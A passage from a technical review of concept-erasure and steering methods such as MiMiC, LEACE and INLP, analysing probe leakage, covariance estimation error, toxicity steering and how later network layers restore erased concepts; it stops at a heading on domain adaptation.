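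Matching covariances can reduce gender differences even in a linear classifier's decisions, because those decisions depend on thresholds. Suppose a classifier labels a biography as a surgeon's if its linear score exceeds 2, and the scores are Gaussian with mean 0 for both genders. If the standard deviation is 1 for women and 1.5 for men, 2.3% of women and 9.1% of men pass the threshold. Mean matching leaves this difference in place, while MiMiC removes it by equalizing the standard deviations. But MiMiC matches the genders over all occupations together, so male and female surgeons can still differ. This may be why some of the gap remained.

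Singh and colleagues also drew 1,000 biographies and counted how many of their nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, had the same gender. After MiMiC, about 52% of the 128 nearest neighbours did. They treat this as chance level because 52% of the biographies describe men, although two biographies drawn at random from such a dataset would share a gender 50.1% of the time. Mean matching was less effective by this measure.

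### Dialect and sentiment

A second experiment varied the amount of bias in a dataset of tweets in African-American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). Each tweet was labelled as positive or negative in sentiment based on its emojis. Half the tweets were in each dialect and half were positive, but the share of AAE tweets that were positive ranged from 50% to 95%. Singh and colleagues moved the SAE vectors towards AAE and trained a logistic regression to predict sentiment.

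With no skew, MiMiC reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.064 to 0.048, and accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 83.8%. At the 95% skew, the gap fell from 0.193 to 0.086, but accuracy dropped from 90.7% to 64.7%. Mean matching did slightly better, with gaps of 0.047 and 0.069, so covariances added nothing here. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives lower accuracies for the same experiment, without explaining the discrepancy.)

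An analysis by He and colleagues helps to explain the loss of accuracy. Let $\beta$ be the difference between the two dialects in the share of positive tweets, which at the strongest skew is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. Take a linear sentiment score that separates positive from negative tweets by the same amount $d$ within each dialect. If the dialects have equal means, then the average positive AAE tweet and the average negative SAE tweet differ by only

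$$(1 - \beta)\,d = 0.1\,d.$$

These two kinds of tweet make up 95% of the data. The argument relies only on the means being equal, so it applies to both mean matching and MiMiC, which each ended at 64.7%.

### Toxic text

For text generation, Singh and colleagues fitted the maps to GPT-2 Large using online comments that people had labeled for toxicity. At each generation step, they moved the last hidden vector if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier.

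The score of the most toxic continuation, averaged over prompts, fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with mean matching and to 0.29 with MiMiC. The toxicity probability, based on scores above 0.5, fell from 0.25 to 0.16 and 0.09, respectively. The text also became less natural, with its perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts it, rising from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7. DExperts, a method that needs additional trained models, did better than both on all three measures (0.21, 0.02 and 27.2).

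Applying MiMiC to every vector instead of only the toxic-looking ones lowered the average worst score to 0.17, below that of any other method in the comparison. But it raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 22.6 to 54.0, while selective use raised it only to 24.2 and a plain shift on every vector only to 23.7. When MiMiC is applied to vectors that were already non-toxic, it gives them a covariance that belongs to neither class.

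### Measures that can miss a readable concept

None of these experiments tests whether a strong nonlinear probe can still predict gender, dialect or toxicity. The occupation and sentiment classifiers are linear and don't predict any of these concepts. The toxicity scores reflect how the model's unchanged output layer responds to the edited vectors. The neighbour count is the closest to such a test, since a vote among neighbours is a nonlinear classifier, but this kind of classifier is weak in high dimensions.

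The example in which the class is the product of three signs illustrates this weakness. Adding 765 coordinates of independent standard Gaussian noise gives each point 768 coordinates. A difference in one sign adds 4 to the squared distance between two points, while the noise adds 1,530 on average, with a standard deviation of 78. Each point's nearest neighbours are therefore an almost even mix of the two classes, although the product of the first three coordinates still always gives the class.

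### Fresh probes on Qwen and Llama

Simai and colleagues trained the missing kind of probe, a network with five hidden layers of 128 units each. For toxicity, they used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with clearly high or low toxicity scores and balanced the two classes, so chance accuracy is 50%. From each prompt they took the last-token vector that Qwen2.5-7B passes to its output layer. For gender, they added a fixed cue to the end of each biography and took the vector at the same point in Llama 2 7B.

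They compared the two matching methods with activation addition, which adds a fixed steering vector, and with their own conditional autoencoder. The table shows how accurately fresh probes predicted the original class:

| Edit | Toxicity, Qwen2.5-7B | Toxicity, map undone | Gender, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | – | 78.1% |
| Mean matching | 99.2% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| Activation addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
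| MiMiC | 71.3% | 84.9% | 89.1% |
| Conditional autoencoder | 77.1% | 77.1% | 63.3% |

At face value, MiMiC removed about two fifths of the toxicity leakage, more than any other method, but made gender 11 points easier for probes to recover. Whether either conclusion is right depends on which vectors Simai and colleagues moved and how they reversed the maps.

### Which vectors moved

If an experimenter moves each class's representations onto the other's, a probe can recover the original class as well as before, even after a perfect edit, because it only has to learn the labels in reverse. Simai and colleagues rule this out for toxicity by steering only away from toxic text.

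For gender, the paper doesn't state whether all biographies had the same target, but the autoencoder's results suggest that they did. After that edit, the output layer gave more probability to words of the target gender than to words of the other gender for 99.2% of the vectors. If the target had always been the opposite of the original gender, a probe that inferred the original gender from this preference would have been right 99.2% of the time. The fresh probe was right only 63.3% of the time. The affine maps presumably followed the same protocol. If the maps swapped the genders instead, the 89.1% is no evidence against MiMiC.

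Simai and colleagues also don't specify whether the affine maps used true labels, but the results for mean matching suggest that they did. Adding the same vector to every representation cannot make a fresh probe more accurate, so an edit that raised accuracy from 86.8% to 99.2% must have treated the two classes differently. Guessed labels would have had to be about 99% accurate to produce this result. The experimenters most likely used the true labels to select the toxic vectors and moved only those.

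A label-dependent map can add information about the class, as Quirke and Belrose warned. Here the vectors came directly from a normalization step, which places both classes on the same surface. Moving only one class takes it off that surface, so a probe could partly be detecting the edit.

During text generation, Simai and colleagues applied each map to every vector, which requires no labels. Used this way, MiMiC is a single invertible function, so it cannot remove any information. A newly trained probe that did worse on the edited vectors would be failing to recover information they still contain.

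### What undoing the map reveals

An adversary who knows the map can apply its inverse before training a probe. Simai and colleagues did this with each map's "analytic inverse", but don't say whether they applied it to all vectors or only to those the map had moved.

The mean matching score shows that the inverse was applied to every vector. Applying it only to the moved vectors would have restored the original data, and the probe would have scored about 86.8%. Instead, it scored 99.2%, the same as before. Applying the inverse to every vector shifts the whole dataset, and a fresh probe can easily adjust to that. This also explains why activation addition had the same score in both columns.

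If Simai and colleagues treated MiMiC in the same way, the undone vectors are an invertible function of the edited ones, and both sets contain exactly the same information. Any probe $f$ for the undone vectors gives a probe for the edited ones,

$$g(x) = f\big(T^{-1}(x)\big),$$

with the same accuracy. A classifier that predicts toxicity from the edited vectors with 84.9% accuracy therefore exists, and the 71.3% understates the leakage by at least 13.6 points. The network evidently found the signal more easily after the inverse had changed the scale of some directions.

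The toxicity experiment provides little evidence that MiMiC removed anything a nonlinear probe could use. Simai and colleagues write that undoing an affine map restores the concept, but it would be more accurate to say that the concept was still there. Probes scored 86.8% on the unedited vectors, only two points more than on the vectors with the map undone, and the paper reports no spread between runs for these figures.

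The comparison with mean matching is more favourable to MiMiC. Equalizing the covariances as well as the means reduced the toxicity that probes could recover from 99.2% to somewhere above 84.9%, though an even stronger probe might close the gap. For gender, the corresponding figures are 93.8% and 89.1%, but there are no results for the undone map.

### Stronger probes

A careful test can try several probes, keep the best result, and also vary the preprocessing. Whitening the edited vectors or applying the inverse map adds no information, but may make the existing information easier for a probe to learn.

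In their erasure experiments, Simai and colleagues trained each probe from three different starting points and reported the highest accuracy. They note that much earlier work used probes with a single hidden layer of 100 units, which would underestimate leakage. The type of probe can also matter. After erasure with their autoencoder on one set of tweets, a four-layer network predicted dialect with 52.9% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for chance.

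Statistical tests of independence also need enough data. On the same erased tweets, a test rejected independence in none of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. Simai and colleagues ran these additional checks only on their own method, so the figures for MiMiC come from one type of probe.

### Covariance errors on new data

Some leakage after MiMiC may come from errors in the estimated covariances, since the map matches the classes exactly only on the vectors used to fit it. For LEACE, He and colleagues show that when the original signal is strong, the squared distance left between the class means, measured after whitening, is proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the dimension and $n$ is the number of examples. Covariance errors grow faster with dimension than errors in the means.

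Suppose the two classes have exactly the same Gaussian distribution, so that the correct map is the identity. A map fitted to $n_0$ and $n_1$ examples will be slightly different. If someone applies it to new examples using their true labels, the edited classes will have covariances that differ by some matrix $\Delta$. To first order, after whitening, the squared entries of $\Delta$ add up to about

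$$\|\Delta\|_F^2 \approx d^2\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right).$$

For equally common classes, the best classifier then has an accuracy of about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\Delta\|_F}{\sqrt{8}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

The training part of Bias in Bios contains about 139,000 men and 120,000 women. With 768 coordinates, the squared entries of $\Delta$ add up to about 9.1, which gives an accuracy of 86%. The corresponding error in the means would give only 52%. Even with a quarter of a million examples, MiMiC can make two identical classes distinguishable to an adversary who knows the map. One who had to estimate $\Delta$ from a second sample of the same size would still reach about 78%.

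In the Llama experiment, Simai and colleagues fitted MiMiC to 50,000 vectors. If these had all 4,096 coordinates, the sum is at least 1,300. The approximation is rough for errors this large, but in principle they are more than enough to allow near-perfect separation. Covariance error could therefore account for the whole rise in gender accuracy from 78.1% to 89.1%, even if higher moments contributed nothing.

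Whether a probe can learn to exploit this error depends on its training data. The covariances agree exactly on the vectors used to fit the map, so a probe can learn from a covariance difference only if it is trained on other edited vectors. He et al. make this possible by keeping the eraser's data separate from the attacker's. One can check for the error directly by comparing the class covariances on held-out vectors, and by training a quadratic probe on some of those vectors and testing it on the rest. Any accuracy above chance would show that the map has not fully matched the covariances of new data.

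### Gaussian samples and random labels

Synthetic data can help show whether leakage comes from covariance errors or higher moments. For each class, a researcher samples from a Gaussian with that class's mean and covariance, drawing as many vectors as the real dataset contains for that class, then fits MiMiC and trains the probe as before. A perfectly estimated map would give the edited Gaussian classes the same distribution, so any leakage on new samples must come from estimation error.

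A second control keeps the real vectors but assigns their labels at random, much like the shuffling test Hamdan and colleagues used for tabular data. The two random classes have the same distribution before the edit, so a probe that beats chance afterwards must be using something the edit introduced.

| Vectors | Labels | Possible causes of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Covariance error, higher moments, traces of the class-specific map |
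| Gaussian, with each class's mean and covariance | Real | Covariance error |
| Real | Random | Covariance error, traces of the class-specific map |

If the real data leak much more than the Gaussian samples, higher moments are a likely cause. Another possible cause is estimation error, which may be larger on the real data because heavy-tailed coordinates make covariances harder to estimate. Measuring the covariances on held-out vectors would show whether the error is larger. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Simai and colleagues report Gaussian or random-label controls for MiMiC.

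### Leakage through topic

Toxic prompts are more common in some topics than in others, so a vector that encodes the topic can also be used to partly predict toxicity. To measure this, Simai and colleagues sorted the prompts into 20 topics by clustering sentence embeddings. The topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy. If an edit leaves the topic fully readable, the best probe will still be at least this accurate.

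MiMiC's 71.3% is almost the same number, but the edit left some information about toxicity beyond what follows from topic, since the figure rises to 84.9% after undoing the map.

Even without that result, the match would prove little. He and colleagues show that a probe must be using additional information about the concept if it predicts the concept better than a related label alone does, but that a probe can miss such information even when the representation contains it. In one of their examples, the related label and the concept are independent coin flips, and the edited representation records only whether they differ. The representation alone doesn't help predict the concept, but together with the related label it determines the concept exactly.

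They found a milder version of this in their chest X-rays. A chest tube, which reveals past treatment, was present in 39% of the images that showed a collapsed lung and in 1% of the others. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts whether a patient has a tube with an AUC of 0.89. After LEACE, an attacker given only the embeddings scored below 0.89, but attackers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

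The equivalent test for toxicity would give the probe the topic as an extra input and measure its accuracy within each of the 20 topics. If the probe did better than always guessing a topic's majority class, the vectors would still contain information about toxicity beyond what the topic provides. An average over all topics isn't enough because it could hide strong leakage in a few of them.

### Other tests with nonlinear probes

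Simai and colleagues appear to have published the only test of the full MiMiC map on language models with fresh nonlinear probes. Other work on nonlinear erasure discusses MiMiC without testing it. For example, Saillenfest and Lemberger aim to match the entire class-conditional distributions, which they describe as a much stronger constraint than matching means and covariances, but they compare their eraser with two other nonlinear methods rather than with MiMiC.

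The closest large-scale evidence comes from Avitan and colleagues, who tested erasers on the middle layers of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The concepts were gender, sycophancy and the safety of a response, giving 39 combinations of model and concept. After LEACE, newly trained two-layer networks beat the majority-class baseline by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Deleting the two directions in which the class covariances differed most reduced this to 8.9 points and raised the number of combinations at chance from 5 to 16.

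Neither edit depends on the label, so neither can have added this leakage. Two directions evidently held about half of the leakage that remained after the means were matched. The other half could come from higher moments or from covariance differences in the remaining directions. MiMiC would have equalized those covariances on the training data.

Avitan and colleagues could not have fitted MiMiC to all of these models without regularizing the covariances. Their training sets contained 7,200 examples, so at least one class had no more than 3,600. That is too few for an invertible covariance matrix in the widest model, whose vectors had 5,376 coordinates.

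*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that training can move a concept out of the means and into the covariances. The researchers kept LEACE active at one layer while training a network on data with land and water backgrounds. At that layer, a newly trained linear probe for the background reached an AUC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe exceeded 0.98. The class means coincided, but the covariances had different orientations. Matching the covariances at that layer would have removed this difference, though further training might then have moved the background into higher moments. Linear probes could recover the background again within two layers of the edit.

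## What later layers do with the edited activations

A new probe is trained on the edited vectors, but the model's later layers keep the weights they learned from the original ones. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave. The model may not use information that a probe recovers easily. It may also fail on vectors from which no probe can recover the concept, because nothing like them occurred during training.

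Suppose the class is again the product of three signs and the rest of the network depends only on $x_1$. A probe with access to all three coordinates always identifies the class, but the network's output has the same distribution in both classes. If every vector is instead replaced with zeros, no probe can identify the class, and the network gives the same answer to every input.

### Information the model does not use

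In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues looked for information that BERT encodes but does not use. They trained linear probes to predict linguistic properties of a word from its final-layer vector. They then removed each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it uses and repeats until new probes do no better than guessing the most common label. They passed the edited vectors to BERT's unchanged output layer and measured how often it predicted the right word. With unedited vectors, BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time.

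| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
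| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. The word itself was in the input, which makes predicting it easy. When BERT had to fill in a hidden word, the same removals lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, so the boundaries were slightly useful.

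INLP is imprecise, since it deleted 585 of 768 directions to remove fine-grained parts of speech. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that in two of three cases, random deletions hurt the model more than INLP did. This did not happen with the two more precise erasers. The large effects in the table are therefore uncertain, though removing phrase boundaries required far fewer deletions.

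Simai and colleagues applied MiMiC at 90% strength while Qwen2.5-7B generated text, and the average toxicity of the continuations fell from 0.163 to 0.034. But a probe can recover the toxicity of the prompt from fully edited vectors with at least 84.9% accuracy, so the output layer evidently made little use of the information the probe relies on.

### How a fixed network depends on moments

Belrose and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to relate a network's average loss to the moments of its input. The same expansion works for any number $F(x)$ that the remaining layers compute, such as the score of one word. If $F$ is smooth enough and the data are bounded, then for inputs with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$,

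$$\mathbb{E}[F(X)] = F(\mu) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \partial_i \partial_j F(\mu)\, \Sigma_{ij} + \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i,j,k} \partial_i \partial_j \partial_k F(\mu)\, M_{ijk} + \dots,$$

where $M_{ijk} = \mathbb{E}[(X_i - \mu_i)(X_j - \mu_j)(X_k - \mu_k)]$. Each moment affects the average only to the extent that the corresponding derivative of $F$ is nonzero.

MiMiC gives the source class the target's $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so the first two terms are the same for both classes. Writing $M'$ for the third moments of the edited source class, the difference between the average outputs is

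$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i,j,k} \partial_i \partial_j \partial_k F(\mu)\, \big(M'_{ijk} - M_{ijk}\big) + \dots$$

If the third and higher derivatives are negligible, the network has the same average output for both classes, even if a probe can tell them apart. If $F(x) = x_1 x_2 x_3$, the formula gives a difference in average output of 2 in the example with three signs, which is the whole distance between the classes.

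Equal averages do not guarantee equal decisions, because even for a quadratic $F$ the variance depends on fourth moments.

Belrose and colleagues also use the expansion to argue that low-order moments should matter first. If every input coordinate lies between 0 and 1, moments shrink as their order rises, and the expansion divides the terms of order $n$ by factorials. Low-order terms should therefore dominate in an untrained network. During training, the derivatives become correlated with the moments, which can make higher-order terms important too. The argument is informal and applies only loosely to hidden activations. Rescaling large activations to lie between 0 and 1 makes the derivatives grow to compensate.

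### Means and covariances first, higher orders later

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) tested this order in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. They trained copies of ResNet18, an image network, from the same initial weights on CIFAR-10 and on three artificial versions of it. All copies then had to classify real CIFAR-10 photographs.

In the crudest version, the images in each class were samples from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the real class, so they looked like coloured noise. For about the first 50 training steps, the network trained on this noise classified real photographs as well as the network trained on photographs did. The other two versions came from generative models that also reproduce higher-order structure. The network trained on the less realistic of these matched the photograph-trained network for about 1,000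 steps, and the network trained on the more realistic one matched it for about 2,000.

Fully connected networks, other convolutional networks and a vision transformer behaved similarly, as did a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. The pretrained network matters because random initial weights average many inputs together, which alone could favour Gaussian statistics.

For a single artificial neuron, Refinetti and colleagues derived the sequence mathematically. Its weights first align with the difference between the class means, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. They then turn towards

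$$\Sigma_w^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the sum of the two class covariances. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical way to separate two groups. Fourth-order statistics correct the direction only after that. Mean matching sets $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ to zero and so removes the first two stages altogether.

The statistics of text can be ordered in a similar way. Belrose and colleagues proved that the moments of a text are the frequencies of token combinations if each token is encoded as a vector with a single 1. They generated text from the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs, and measured how well the Pythia language models predicted it at different points in training. Their loss on this text reached a low between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,024. It fell again as the models learned to infer the statistics of a passage from its earlier tokens.

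*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that image generators use only pairwise correlations between pixels for roughly their first 1,000 training steps. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) splits images into Fourier amplitudes, which determine pairwise correlations, and phases, which carry higher-order correlations. Networks learned to use the amplitudes first. The reason for this order is less certain. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may simply learn the most frequent patterns first, and that low-order statistics happen to describe the frequent patterns in natural data well.

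### Images with another class's mean and covariance

If a network relies only on means and covariances, it should assign an image to a different class once the image has that class's statistics. Belrose and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by using affine maps to give images of one class the mean and covariance of another. They counted the new class as the correct answer, such as "bird" for airplanes given the statistics of birds. Random answers would score 10%, and a network that still recognized the original classes would score close to zero.

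ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2 networks of several sizes were trained on unedited photographs for 65,536 steps of 128 images each and tested on the edited images along the way. All of the networks scored well above 10% at some point. ConvNeXt peaked at just over 40% after 1,024 steps, less than 2% of the way through training. Accuracy then declined and was often below 10% by the end. The means and covariances still indicated the new class, but the networks had largely stopped relying on them.

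A simpler edit gave each pixel coordinate the range of values it has in the target class and left the correlations between pixels mostly intact. Networks tended to assign these images to the target class between about steps 16 and 4,096, peaking at step 512. The earlier peak fits the idea that networks learn from means before covariances.

The 40% peak may understate how strongly the early networks depended on these statistics. A network still misclassifies many ordinary photographs after 1,024 steps, so some of the other answers were probably mistakes of the same kind. The later decline was small on simple datasets such as handwritten digits, where Belrose and colleagues suggest that the first two moments are already enough to produce realistic images. Network size made little difference.

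The late checkpoints are more relevant to erasure and steering because people usually edit finished models. But this experiment edited the pixels, which then passed through the entire network. After an edit to a hidden layer, fewer layers remain for higher-order differences to influence. Refinetti and colleagues also cite a theoretical study by Fischer and colleagues, in which Gaussian correlations dominated processing in internal layers, while input layers also responded to higher-order correlations.

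After the last hidden layer, the model applies only a linear map, which gives each word a score, and a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. If the hidden vector $x$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the scores $Ux + c$ have mean $U\mu + c$ and covariance $U\Sigma U^\top$. MiMiC applied here therefore equalizes the means and covariances of all word scores, and higher-order differences can affect the average probabilities only through the softmax.

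### Frozen probes for gender and occupation

Simai and colleagues tested the two kinds of matching on frozen classifiers. They trained one probe for gender and one for occupation on unedited vectors from Bias in Bios, then moved the vectors of female biographies towards those of male ones without retraining the probes. The conversion rate is the share of moved vectors that the gender probe labels as male. The last column gives the gender gap, the same measure that Singh and colleagues used.

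| Model | Edit | Conversion | Occupation accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Mean matching | 99.97% | 78.18% | 0.109 |
| BERT | MiMiC | 99.86% | 73.95% | 0.154 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Mean matching | 99.94% | 84.21% | 0.115 |
| DeepSeek 7B | MiMiC | 99.84% | 78.13% | 0.178 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mean matching | 99.56% | 82.28% | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MiMiC | 99.85% | 77.12% | 0.141 |

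After either edit, the gender probe almost always predicted the intended gender, so matching the covariances could add very little. On unedited vectors, the occupation probe scored 80.5% for BERT, 84.8% for DeepSeek and 83.4% for Llama. Mean matching lowered these scores by at most 2.4 percentage points, whereas MiMiC lowered them by more than 6. The gender gap was also larger after MiMiC in all three models.

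For toxicity in Qwen, matching covariances as well as means did help with conversion. A frozen probe labelled 79.5% of the moved toxic vectors as non-toxic after mean matching and 93.7% after MiMiC, which matches both. But the accuracy of a frozen topic probe fell from 52.0% before any edit to 47.9% with mean matching and 41.7% with MiMiC. The gap in topic accuracy between toxic and non-toxic prompts narrowed from 0.195 to 0.121 with mean matching and 0.160 with MiMiC.

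Text generation can reveal damage that frozen probes miss. Simai and colleagues used MiMiC to steer Llama 2 7B towards one gender. Compared with the unedited model, the number of words marking that gender in the generated text rose from 27 to 109, and perplexity rose from 2.28 to 3.53. With activation addition, the text contained 32 such words and perplexity was 2.36.

Simai and colleagues found a more extreme example with their own autoencoder. Encoding and decoding Qwen's vectors without changing the concept lowered the frozen topic probe's score by less than three points. But using decoded vectors at every step of generation made the text unusable, with a perplexity in the thousands instead of 3.44. They attribute this to reconstruction errors, and they got usable text by adding only the difference between two decoded vectors to the original vector.

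### Why retraining can reverse the ranking

When Singh and colleagues retrained the occupation classifier after the edit, MiMiC left a smaller gender gap on BERT than mean matching did (0.093 against 0.141). With frozen classifiers, mean matching left the smaller gap. These results are compatible because a retrained classifier depends on what the edited vectors contain, while a frozen one depends on whether the edit preserves the features it already uses.

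Consider a frozen linear classifier with the score $a^\top x + c$. After mean matching, two women's scores differ by exactly as much as before. After MiMiC, the score of a moved vector is

$$a^\top\big(m' + A(x - m)\big) + c = (Aa)^\top(x - m) + a^\top m' + c,$$

because $A$ is symmetric. For the moved class, the edit has in effect replaced the classifier's weights $a$ with $Aa$. Nobody chose these new weights to predict occupation.

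The damage can be large if the covariances differ because men and women have different jobs. Suppose a single coordinate encodes three occupations, at −1, 0 and 1, in the same way for both genders. Of the women, 45% work in each of the outer occupations and 10% in the middle one. Of the men, 10% work in each of the outer occupations and 80% in the middle one. The variance is 0.9 for women and 0.2 for men. A classifier with boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5 always identifies the occupation correctly, and mean matching changes nothing because both means are already 0.

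MiMiC multiplies the women's values by $\sqrt{0.2/0.9} \approx 0.47$, which moves women in the outer occupations to −0.47 and 0.47. The frozen classifier then assigns every woman to the middle occupation, which is wrong for 90% of them, but it still classifies all the men correctly. A retrained classifier can move its boundaries to −0.25 and 0.25 and classify everyone correctly. In real data, where scores overlap, a retrained classifier may also benefit from the equal spreads.

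Covariance errors may add to the problem. Occupation accuracy was lower with MiMiC than with mean matching, by 4.2 points for BERT (768 coordinates per vector), 5.2 for Llama (2,048) and 6.1 for DeepSeek (4,096). Three models are too few to establish a trend, but estimation error would produce this pattern. The two studies also differ in that Singh and colleagues moved men's representations towards women's and used logistic regression, while Simai and colleagues moved women's towards men's and used a neural network with five hidden layers.

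Retraining a classifier on edited activations can make the edit look less fair. In *LEACE*'s BERT experiments, linear erasure reduced the gender gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the occupation classifier on the erased vectors raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but also raised the gap to 0.158. The refitted classifier presumably relies on other features related to both occupation and gender.

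### How the concept comes back

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token and repeatedly mixes them through attention. In simplified form, attention updates the vector at position $t$ by

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \sum_s w_{ts} V h_s,$$

where $V$ is a learned matrix and the weights $w_{ts}$ depend on how well the vectors at positions $t$ and $s$ fit together. If someone edits only the last token's vector, the earlier tokens still carry the concept, and the next attention layer can copy it back. Simai and colleagues edited the vectors just before the output layer for this reason. They report that later attention to unedited positions partly undoes edits to earlier layers, though they give no measurements.

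Editing every position separately might not be enough. Suppose one token's vector contains a random sign $u$ and another's contains $v = zu$, where $z$ is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. Each vector then has the same distribution in both classes, so MiMiC would leave both unchanged. But attention weights depend on products of vectors at two positions, and here $uv = z$, which identifies the class. Removing this signal would require matching the joint distribution over positions.

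The concept can also return without information from other positions, because nonlinear layers can turn a higher-order difference back into a difference between means. For instance, a layer that computes $x_1 x_2 x_3$ lets a linear probe read the class in the three-sign example again. Experiments by Elazar and colleagues fit this explanation. The researchers removed linear information about parts of speech from all ordinary tokens at one layer of BERT, then trained new probes at later layers. After removal at any of the first seven layers, the later probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Removal in the second half of the network lowered their scores by 17 to 46 points, perhaps because fewer layers remained to restore the information.

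Some of this recovery could have come from the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which Elazar and colleagues left unedited. Recovery was also weaker when BERT had to fill in hidden words. After removal at the second layer, later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common part of speech.

### Linear classifiers with many classes

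The output layer can expose the concept too, because choosing the highest-scoring word is a nonlinear step, even though the scores themselves are linear. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this was overlooked in earlier arguments that a linear output layer could not recover a linearly erased concept.

The argument does hold under the paper's assumptions when the classifier has only two possible outputs. The classifier's decision is then a single bit, set by whether $\theta^\top x + \phi$ is positive. An adversary who sees only this bit can use it as a guess for the concept, reverse it or ignore it, and each of these is another linear rule. If no linear rule predicts the concept from the vectors, the bit can't either. The proof restricts the classifiers to two fixed probability values.

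With more outputs, the linear boundaries divide the space into several regions, and the chosen output can reveal the class, as in the four-quadrant example. MiMiC would prevent this in that example but not in the three-sign example, where a linear classifier with eight outputs reveals the class. Each output has a different weight vector $\theta = (\pm 1, \pm 1, \pm 1)$. For an input $x$, the score $\theta^\top x$ is 3 if $\theta = x$ and at most 1 otherwise, so the highest-scoring output identifies $x$ and therefore its class.

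Ravfogel and colleagues checked whether this happens with real biographies. They applied a linear eraser to BERT vectors until logistic regression predicted gender at most 2 points better than always guessing the more common gender. They then trained a pipeline in which one linear classifier assigned each biography one of $k$ arbitrary labels and a second predicted gender from the label alone. With four to eight labels, the pipeline recovered gender almost perfectly.

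This pipeline was an adversary trained to reveal gender. Classifiers trained to distinguish pairs of occupations leaked much less about gender, as the binary theorem would suggest. An ordinary language model's output layer falls between these two cases. It has enough outputs to expose a concept, but its training rewards this only where the concept helps predict the next word.

### Editing every layer

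If later layers can restore a concept, one response is to remove it again at each of them. *LEACE* introduced this method, called concept scrubbing. It fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, passes the edited vectors to the second layer and fits the next eraser there. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model would be unreliable, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive.

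The researchers removed linear information about parts of speech from the input to every block of several language models. The table shows the models' next-token prediction loss in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. For the random control, the researchers deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions. The last column shows the loss of a model that uses only token frequencies.

| Model | Unedited | Random control | Scrubbed | Token frequencies only |
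|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Parts of speech are central to grammar, so a large loss is unsurprising, and removing a narrower concept might raise it less. But the scrubbed Pythia models in the table did worse than a model that uses no context. Missing information alone need not cause this, since a model without grammatical information could still predict from token frequencies. The frozen layers probably made confident wrong predictions from vectors unlike those they were trained on. An older eraser did even more damage, with a loss of 3.24 for LLaMA 7B, so the size of the loss also depends on how precisely the edit targets the concept.

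Storing the vectors between layers while fitting the erasers took up to 500 gigabytes in these experiments. Recomputing them instead avoids the storage but makes the total computation grow with the square of the number of layers.

MiMiC would be harder to use at every layer than a linear eraser. A linear eraser for a concept with few classes changes only a few directions, whereas MiMiC needs a full matrix for each layer. For Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per vector, this means about 537 million numbers for each class to be moved, or 8% of the size of the model. Someone would also have to know or guess the class at every layer, and each map would add covariance errors to the vectors that the next map depends on.

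## The same failures in domain adaptation

Researchers were matching means and covariances for domain adaptation years before they tried it for removing concepts. In domain adaptation, a classifier trained on one dataset (the source) has to work on another (the target) whose features have a different distribution. For example, a developer might train an object classifier on photographs from product pages and then use it on webcam images. Usually only the source examples have labels, so the developer can't retrain the classifier on the target.

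In domain adaptation, the domain takes the place of the concept. The edit is meant to give source and target features the same distribution, so that a classifier trained on the edited source works on the target. This can fail because the two distributions still differ beyond their means and covariances. It can also fail when the distributions match completely, if one class in the source lines up with a different class in the target. Both problems also apply to concept erasure.

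### CORAL

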